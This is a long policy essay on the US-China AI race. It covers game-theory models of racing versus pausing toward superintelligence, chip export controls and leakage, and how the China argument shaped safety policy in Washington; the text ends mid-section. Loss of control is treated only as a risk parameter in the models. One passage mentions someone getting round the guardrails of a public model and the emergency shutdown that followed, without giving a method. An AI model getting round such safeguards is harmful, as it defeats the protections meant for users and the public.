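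In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, only more slowly, and if it does, nothing goes wrong. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they based on surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of the chance of extinction are around 5%, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about that bad. The 15% figure is a reasonable guess, but the surveys asked about AI in general, and nobody has measured the extra risk of racing compared with a perfectly safe pause.

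Four worlds follow, depending on what each state does best in reply to the other:

- In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In the Trust world, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to be the only one to pause.
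- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

Uncertainty greatly favours restraint. Roussel and colleagues plot two levels of uncertainty. At the lower one, with evenly matched rivals and a winner who takes everything, their formulas make a joint pause possible once C passes about 1.6 and the only stable outcome once C passes about 8.9. A stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is one that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Confident claims that superintelligence is a few years away and a matter of scale therefore do some harm even if they are correct, because they make racing look more likely to succeed.

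### The case for a trust game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. Aschenbrenner relies on something like this logic when he dismisses a safety treaty. Inspections and reassurance could be enough in a trust game, but stopping this kind of race would take rewards or punishments that change each side's incentives.

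In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own premises that the race to superintelligence is a trust game. If superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other military, AI would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals would otherwise keep up or step in. But control is hardest during a sudden leap, since methods that worked on weaker systems may fail and there is no time to invent new ones. Losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be the worst possible security failure for the country that built it. If the system stays under control, the few people who command it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature as easily as they could a foreign enemy. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a rival might attack first.

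If all this makes racing bad even for the winner, then a state that believes its rival will hold back should hold back too. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2, which is less than it would get from joint restraint, as their argument requires, and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint has the higher expected value if the other side is even 12% likely to hold back. The numbers are invented, though, and that low threshold depends mostly on the gap between 10 and 2.

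Katzke and Futerman also give an example that points the other way. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if America doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build. With the same fears, it would stop if an agreement with inspections brought the 20% below 10%. This is the best reply to people who think the race is inevitable, but it assumes that such inspections would work.

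*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, models two equally capable countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. Suppose that a country at the baseline pace has only a 10% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 90%, a gain worth 40% of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If the shared loss is smaller than that gain, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is larger, the game is a coordination game, which here is much the same as a trust game.

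Even in the coordination game, a joint race remains stable. In the RAND model, one accelerating country imposes the full harm on everyone, whoever wins, so a country that holds back alone gains no safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses alone does reduce the danger, because it might still win. Whether a country with a lead gains any safety by slowing down alone depends on this difference.

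### A worked example

The following numbers are this reference's own, put into the payoff rule that Roussel and colleagues use. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side C. The two states start level, so each wins half the time if both do the same thing, and a racer beats a pauser 90% of the time. One state's expected payoffs are:

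| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| State races | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing gains the state 0.265 and adds 13.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Pausing is better if C is above 0.265 divided by 0.135, or about 2. If the rival races, pausing loses the state 0.325 and reduces the risk by only 1.5 points, from 15% to 13.5%, because the rival will probably win anyway. Pausing is then better only if C is above 0.325 divided by 0.015, or about 21.7.

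Racing is therefore best whatever the rival does if C is below about 2, and pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above about 21.7. Between those values, the two states are in a trust game, in which each should pause only if it thinks the rival is likely enough to pause too. The minimum likelihood is 67% at a C of 3, 38% at 5 and 14% at 10.

Losing less badly also helps. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the thresholds fall to about 1.1 and 14.9.

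Suppose one side has a lead. It wins 80% of the time if both sides do the same, 97% if it alone races and 50% if it alone pauses. If the laggard races, pausing lowers the leader's chance of a safe win from 68% to 50% and the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 7.5%. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C exceeds 2.4 (0.18 divided by 0.075), compared with 21.7 at parity.

The laggard has less to lose. If both pause, it wins 20% of the time. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of a safe win rises to 42.5%, but the risk rises by 7.5 points. The 22.5-point gain outweighs the added risk until C reaches 3, so the laggard races up to that point. When C is between 2.4 and 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is the Subversion outcome. Above 3, the only stable outcome is for both to pause.

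A lead lets the leader be cautious, but whether it stays cautious depends on the laggard. When C is between 2 and 3, a lead does slight harm, because evenly matched rivals who trusted each other could pause together, while a laggard with a 20% chance of winning would rather gamble.

The assumption that a leader who pauses alone still wins half the time is generous. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, racing improves a state's odds by the same factor whether or not it is ahead. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would then win only about 31% of the time if it paused alone. It would pause whatever the laggard did only if C were above about 8.1, and the laggard would join a pause only if C were above 3.7, so between those values the two states are back in the trust game. The lead still helps, but much less if a pause uses up most of it.

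| Situation | Both can pause stably if C is above | Both pausing is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Level race, safe loss worth 0 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Level race, safe loss worth 0.3 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| Leader wins 50% if it pauses alone, safe loss worth 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Leader wins 50% if it pauses alone, safe loss worth 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Leader wins 31% if it pauses alone, safe loss worth 0 | 3.7 | 8.1 |

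The fourth row supports one part of the entente strategy. If the laggard expects a tolerable defeat, it stops racing at a C of 1.8 instead of 3, so an offer to share the benefits of AI helps, provided the laggard believes it. Speeches about permanent military superiority have the opposite effect. In a related result from *The IAEA Solution*, a model published by GovAI, a leader can sometimes get a laggard to hold back by sharing other technical discoveries, but when the rewards of winning are high, this works only for some sizes of gap.

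Nobody knows what values governments put on C. A C of 3 means that the drop from losing to catastrophe is three times as large as the drop from winning to losing. Someone who has thought seriously about extinction would probably choose a much larger number. An official who believes that falling behind China is as bad as anything that could happen has a C of roughly zero, and so races with or without a lead. Hegseth's remark that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment also implies a low C.

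The example also assumes that somebody eventually builds superintelligence even if both sides pause. Katzke and Futerman instead consider a pact under which nobody builds it and each side keeps what it has. If a state valued that outcome at 0.8, it would prefer joint restraint to racing alone at any value of C, since racing alone is worth at most 0.765. A state content with the present balance of power therefore has a much stronger reason to agree to a ban than to a slower race, though a state that resents that balance may not.

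Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which paid more but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead.

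This fits the models, but the evidence is thin. The researchers had planned to test whether people play more safely when the risk is greater, and found no difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. They looked at position in the race only afterwards, and whether the effect of being ahead is statistically significant depends on which variables they include. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a loss of control would hurt everyone.

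### Spending the lead

Most of these models treat the race as a single choice, but a country uses up a real lead over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment, and they think the results may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady pace, more slowly than AI can at full speed. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

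In this model, the leader pauses, or slows to the pace of safety research, while the follower races to catch up. Once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety research does. The leader always ends up giving away its lead in exchange for the follower's restraint afterwards. A seven-month lead would last seven months if the leader stopped completely and fourteen if it went at half speed.

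The argument that a lead gives the leader room to slow down fails if the follower keeps racing once it has caught up. In one of the model's numerical cases, a leader that slows down until the follower draws level and then has to race again earns 0.3396 for every unit of profit it started with, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That small difference is enough for the leader to refuse to slow down. Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead for some months of safety work doesn't address this problem, because it leaves out what happens when those months end.

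Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race if the danger is low, and that either restraint or racing is possible if it is moderate. If the danger is high, racing by both firms cannot be sustained, because even a short pause is worthwhile. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader never slows down, because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a reason to fund it whichever country is ahead.

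The RAND model also has a version with many rounds, in which each country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does. Cooperation lasts if both value the steady gains along the way. The threat works best when AGI still seems far off. If each round might be the last, the countries have few future gains to lose, so agreement gets harder as the technology gets closer. But Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding catastrophic risks that build up during development could create conditions for cooperation.

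### What the models leave out

Most of the models that support a national lead treat each country as one player, but companies build the systems. Armstrong and colleagues derived a rule in which the leader's safety depends on its gap over the second team, and the teams closest to the leading American lab are other American labs. A seven-month lead over China therefore doesn't let Anthropic be more cautious without losing ground to OpenAI.

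Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model this competition between firms, which have to divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. They find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that stopped alone would only hand the prize to another. A government could fix this by holding all its labs to the same limits. A national lead therefore improves safety only if the leading state is willing to regulate its own companies, and the models assume it will.

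They also assume that both sides know the risk. Suppose both governments in the worked example believed that racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%. The leader would then pause whatever the laggard did only if C were above about 10.4, instead of 2.4, and the laggard would race until C reached 11, instead of 3. If only the laggard underestimated the risk, the leader would pause and the laggard would overtake it half the time. A safety advocate who persuades Washington but nobody in Beijing may produce this result.

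Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the creation of government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since rescinded. Better evidence now comes from industry and science. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back international work on tools for slowing frontier AI, after Amodei called for the same thing. But public concern can rise for years without changing the minds of the officials who choose between racing and pausing.

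All these agreements depend on each side noticing when the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues point out that in every game they study, a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Labs keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a delay makes restraint harder to sustain at moderate levels of danger, because a firm that races in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Above a certain delay, joint restraint stops being stable at all. Musk's suggestion of slowing only public releases would lengthen the delay.

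Better monitoring does not always help, though, and partial verification may do more harm than none. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide when to stop for good, and each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. They race until disaster if trust is low and almost always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, either can happen, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

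Finally, most of the models assume a fixed gap between the two sides, but Chinese labs already gain months by learning from American models. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such second-mover advantages, which would change both countries' strategies. If following is easy and coming second is nearly as good as coming first, the side behind has less reason to gamble, but the leader also gets less from its investment.

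Theft can shrink a lead more abruptly. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) could close much of the gap almost for free, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Tight security costs money and may deter the best researchers. In the worked example, a theft that wiped out the lead would return the rivals to the level race, where they can pause without trusting each other only if C is above 21.7.

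## Chip export controls as the means of keeping a lead

Game-theory models usually assume a lead, but in practice a government has to maintain it. Washington does this mainly by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them.

### From chips to months

Supporters of chip controls argue that the United States can use them to widen its lead in AI, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute. Very few firms can make the chips, even fewer can make the machines those firms depend on, and the United States can restrict exports of both. Supporters expect that with fewer chips, Chinese labs will train their best models later.

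The claim about scarcity is solid. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Washington can reach TSMC and ASML through the foreign direct product rule, which lets it require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that American dominance in chips depends on suppliers in Asia and Europe that are hard to replace, so Washington still needs its allies to cooperate.

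Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is the best example of the controls having an effect. In 2019 it designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the company produced no more AI chips until 2024. Chris McGuire, a technology official in the Biden White House, gives this account in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview. He thinks China could eventually learn to make almost everything in the supply chain except the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

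How much time a shortage of chips costs a lab is much less clear.

### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips that stayed under the limits. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted most of those chips too. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

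Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. In 2025 his administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, and then lifted the block after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president in person, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). That December Trump also agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this official in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

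The export conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number that go to American users, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and that the US government collects a 25% tariff on them en route.

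Washington approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The main obstacle was Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each firm's allowance of up to 100,000 had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more and had not explained why.

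On 16 November 2026 the bureau restricted Chinese companies' access to rented compute. An exporter now needs a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a small cluster (about 760 Nvidia H100 chips). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences unless the buyer is American. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exception for compute that serves only commercial recommendation systems. The new rule also formally ended Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers of access to chips and had not been enforced by Trump's officials.

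Congress may soon take some of these choices away from the president. Its leaders have agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The first would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The second would require exporters to track where advanced chips go, and the third would extend the limits on chip-making equipment to more foreign suppliers.

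### Why estimates of the lead disagree

According to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips but only about seven months behind in AI models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, yet the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

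| What the estimate compares | United States and China |
|---|---|
| Private investment in AI in 2025 (Stanford) | $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion |
| World's AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% and about 10% |
| Best chips in 2025 (McGuire) | Nvidia's about 4 times as powerful as Huawei's |
| Best models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | China 7 months behind |
| Best models in late 2026 (80,000 Hours) | China about 6.5 months behind |
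| Best models if China could not learn from American ones (ChinaTalk) | China 13 or 14 months behind |
| Model scores in March 2026 (Stanford) | United States 2.7% ahead |

Most of these figures can be true together, because money and chips are inputs and ability grows much more slowly than they do. At Aschenbrenner's growth rates, compute and algorithms together multiply the frontier's effective compute by roughly nine each year, so a country with one-seventh of the compute would reach the same point about ten or eleven months later. Copying from American labs could shorten that to the observed six or seven months. So if the controls work only moderately well, one should expect a huge advantage in chips and a modest lead in models.

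The investment figure also overstates the gap because it leaves out Chinese state money. The 2.7% figure probably understates the gap, since two models can get similar overall scores while one is much better at the hardest tasks. Comparisons of released models also leave out systems that American labs use only in-house, so the real lead may be larger than any of the model figures suggest. Most of the best Chinese models, however, are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so even one that is seven months behind may matter more to the world than its rank suggests. Rhodium Group calls them near-frontier and describes Western companies moving routine work onto them to save money.

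Estimates of Chinese chip output also vary, but less than the argument over them suggests. The Commerce Department said that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 in 2026, double the year before, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. McGuire compared these figures with Nvidia's five million chips, each five or six times as powerful, which puts the computing power of Huawei's output at roughly 1% of Nvidia's. He estimated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027, which even on generous assumptions would take around two-thirds of TSMC's yearly output.

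Those numbers are a year old, and Huawei has since brought its next chip forward by three quarters to early 2027, but only an enormous error would close a gap of that size. If China's own output is this small, most of its compute must come from elsewhere, mostly from Nvidia.

### Where the chain leaks

Some of those chips were smuggled. Huang acknowledged under oath on 1 December 2026 that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The total number smuggled is unknown. Hindustan Times reports that China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, including Blackwells, but that insiders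 consider them far too few for its training needs.

The 2023 US rule barred companies from sending advanced chips to a third country "for" a Chinese firm, but it did not state whether a data centre in Malaysia could rent computing time to that firm. Many people assumed that it could, and Southeast Asia became a major buyer of American chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that such rentals were always illegal, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Chinese firm Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

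ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents a fifth of its compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. According to the German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), the Institute for Progress puts the rented share of China's compute at 23%. The institute also expected rentals to provide about half of China's growth in compute in 2027.

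ChinaTalk's six-month figure refers to a lead in compute. Under the rough conversion above, a lab that loses a third of its compute falls behind by only about two months. The delay would be longer if all the lab's big clusters are abroad, since it can't train a flagship model on what remains. People close to the companies told Reuters that Zhipu's next model could slip from November into 2027, and that Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas compute (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). These are forecasts that anonymous sources made soon after the rule, but they are the most direct evidence so far that controls can delay Chinese labs by months.

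The main doubt is about enforcement. Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau has published no criteria for granting it. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects the bureau to fix this.

The licensed H200s could undo all of this. According to Institute for Progress figures, China will have compute equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026, including about 390,000 abroad. Washington has approved more than twice that many chips for Chinese buyers. H200s are roughly as fast as H100s, and those waiting in Hong Kong alone equal about a third of China's total. Beijing's import limits, not American policy, are currently keeping them out.

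Chip controls do not directly prevent distillation from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI both report disrupting attempts at it by people they link to Chinese labs, although Moonshot denies that its gains with Kimi K3 came from distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects measures against distillation to hurt some Chinese labs soon, because they rely on it to refine models between big releases. Limits on compute constrain the long initial training runs, so their effects come later.

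Chinese labs also get more out of each chip. *Great Power Antinomies* argues from DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 that the controls either don't matter, because DeepSeek managed without forbidden chips, or don't work, because it got them anyway. But a control can slow a lab that still produces good models, and DeepSeek could have built R1 partly on chips it bought legally before the rules tightened. American labs can adopt the same efficiency techniques and run them on many more chips. The dilemma does show that the controls can't stop Chinese progress, but their better-informed supporters claim only that they delay it.

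### Deny or sell

Washington has never settled whether to keep American chips from China or sell enough of them to keep China dependent.

Supporters of denying China advanced chips think compute decides who leads in frontier AI and that the next few years matter most. They say Chinese labs use American chips when they have the choice. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had trained six of their leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can only rent or smuggle. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, calls controls on chip-making equipment crucial and told the Senate in June that America's lead "has to be sustained", according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). Some supporters also worry about the Chinese military. Reuters reported that a university with close ties to it bought Nvidia H200 chips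 in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist.

Huang argues the opposite, that barring American companies from selling to China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and later compete abroad. Allowing sales, he argues, keeps Chinese developers building for American hardware. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put this more crudely in 2025 when he talked about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Kessler similarly argues that controlled sales of the H200 strengthen the American technology industry. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece broadly favourable to the hawks, still treats Huang's point about Huawei as the strongest argument against them.

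Nvidia and the US government both have a financial interest in chip sales to China. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, about 8%, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026. The government collects a tariff on H200s. McGuire points out that once the rule let Nvidia sell chips to China that were slightly better than the best Chinese ones, Nvidia had an incentive to exaggerate how good the Chinese chips were.

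The main disagreement is over whether an Nvidia chip sold to China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to it. If demand for Huawei's chips exceeds what it can make, Nvidia's sales give China more compute without reducing Huawei's sales. McGuire's production figures suggest that this was the case in 2025. The argument for selling gets stronger if Huawei's production catches up with demand, because Nvidia could then take customers from it. Selling can also make China dependent on Nvidia only if China is willing to buy. After Lutnick's remark, Chinese officials told companies to avoid the H20, and in 2026 they held back the H200.

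The case for export controls also depends on how soon AI can improve itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places self-improving AI at the centre of the dispute. Many AI researchers now expect AI to take over AI research within two or three years. On that view, denying China chips looks right, because who has compute during those years matters far more than Huawei's market share in 2035. Anyone who expects slower progress has good reason to care about market share.

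The administration has been inconsistent. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Commerce also let Nvidia pass on comments from Alibaba and ByteDance about the conditions for selling to them. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed the November rule, a few days after Huang resigned over an affair with Megaspeed's head, whom American officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. China denies this. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, thinks the scandal produced the rule. A week later, Trump helped Huang return to his job. Such quick changes in policy are a reason to doubt that export controls can provide years of careful work.

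### Where the time went

How a lead grows matters for safety. The controls can slow Chinese labs, so that Chinese systems of a given power arrive later and American labs can take longer over theirs. They can also leave more chips for American labs, in which case the lead grows because American labs build dangerous systems sooner. The January 2026 rules were meant to protect this second effect by requiring exporters to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The rules placed no conditions on the American labs that would get those chips.

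The clearest safety benefit of a lead so far came from a delayed release. Anthropic could hold Claude Mythos Preview back from the public while its partners fixed security flaws, because no rival had released a comparable model. Rhodium Group expected China to have one within months. If a Chinese lab had published one in the same week, holding Mythos back would have achieved little. The lead of a few months gave Anthropic time to take precautions, though these were against misuse and not loss of control.

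Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to guard against loss of control. That is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, at one company, in the fifth year of the controls. Export powers have also been used once to stop an American model directly. After someone found a way round the guardrails on Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, an export-control shutdown cut off all its users within days of launch. But that was an emergency measure against misuse, which the government could have taken without a lead.

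The lead may have done more than this. Labs might have tested their models even less if China had been level with them, but nobody can check whether that is true. A lab or government could provide better evidence by committing in advance to a length of delay for a given size of lead, and then keeping to it. Companies could also publish the share of their compute they use for safety research, so that outsiders could see whether it rises as the lead grows.

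The November rule makes it possible to test whether American labs will use a longer lead to make AI safer. If ChinaTalk is right that the rule adds six months to their lead, that is at least twice the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has proposed for powerful new models. The labs could adopt such a wait in 2027 and still have a longer lead than before the rule. If they keep to their old schedules or speed up, they will not have used the extra time.

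## What the China argument has done to safety rules in Washington

No federal law requires an American lab to use its lead for safety. People who back the strongest state hope to change that from inside the government by arguing that safety is a matter of national security. Some have been making this argument since about 2021, long enough to see what officials have done with it.

### How safety advocates gained access

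Talk of an AI race with China reached Washington before most AI safety rules did. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence circles took notice. The same year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer.

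In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, turned this talk into recommendations. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Defense Department and AI companies, and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

Some of the people who then made policy came from AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's money partly on preventing global catastrophes, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford before working for Schmidt's commission. According to WIRED, several people who had overlapped at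 CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the October 2022 chip controls. They included Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic.

A small group, several of whom feared a catastrophe from AI, helped write one of the most important technology policies of the decade. The policy restricted what Chinese labs could buy but set no limits on AI development by American labs.

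Critics say that these people helped to start a new cold war. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 officials moved from worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying that China, as an authoritarian state, might misuse it or reach AGI first. Speeding up American companies and slowing Chinese ones followed naturally from that. Amadori and colleagues cite an Axios report in which Biden's senior officials privately gave much the same account, saying they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first.

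Washington would have turned against China without help from anybody in AI safety. Trump's first administration had cut Huawei off from TSMC before Schmidt's commission finished its work, and defence contractors were making the case for a race for their own reasons. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending America three to one on AI, and his company won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. People who thought AGI was close also had a motive for slowing Chinese labs that was unrelated to patriotism, since every extra lab near the frontier is another place where someone might lose control.

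The reply that export controls won goodwill for safety rules at home is much weaker. Biden did order companies to submit safety reports in 2023, but Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office and continued the AI race with China.

### Who pushed the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the history of how technology companies and their allies have used the race with China to advance a policy agenda. One of the co-authors, Yi-Ling Lu, summarised the paper in the Transformer article, drawing on testimony to Congress, submissions to government, newspaper adverts, grants, contracts and the careers of officials.

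They find that the story of a race with China has persisted even as people have used it to argue for different policies. Under Biden, influence lay with Schmidt, CSET, RAND, their funders and Amodei. Many of them expected AGI soon and thought that whoever got it first would dominate permanently, so the race was a reason to deny China chips. Under Trump, influence passed to a circle around the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser from that circle, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and to David Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. The race then became a reason to sell chips and cut regulation.

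Companies have also used the China argument for narrower requests. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration in 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite the copyright argument as a case of a company using the race to oppose a specific rule. At one event in September 2025, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, emphasised the chance to spread American technology abroad, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

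This kind of history shows who made the argument and who gained from it, but not whether the argument caused the policy. Officials may have wanted the policy anyway, and Lu accepts that some of the people involved sincerely believe in the race. The researchers were also not neutral to begin with. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the American story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction" in 2025. But Open Philanthropy is the main funder of Transformer and also pays for the centre where Lu works, so Transformer and Lu were writing against their own interest when they described Open Philanthropy's role.

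Safety advocates who use the race with China to get a hearing in Washington are making an argument that richer people also make, often to remove safety rules. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". One of its stated aims is to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

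### Executive Order 14409

The best evidence that the strategy works is an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. His administration had spent a year cutting AI rules, but it started drafting this one after the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed federal officials.

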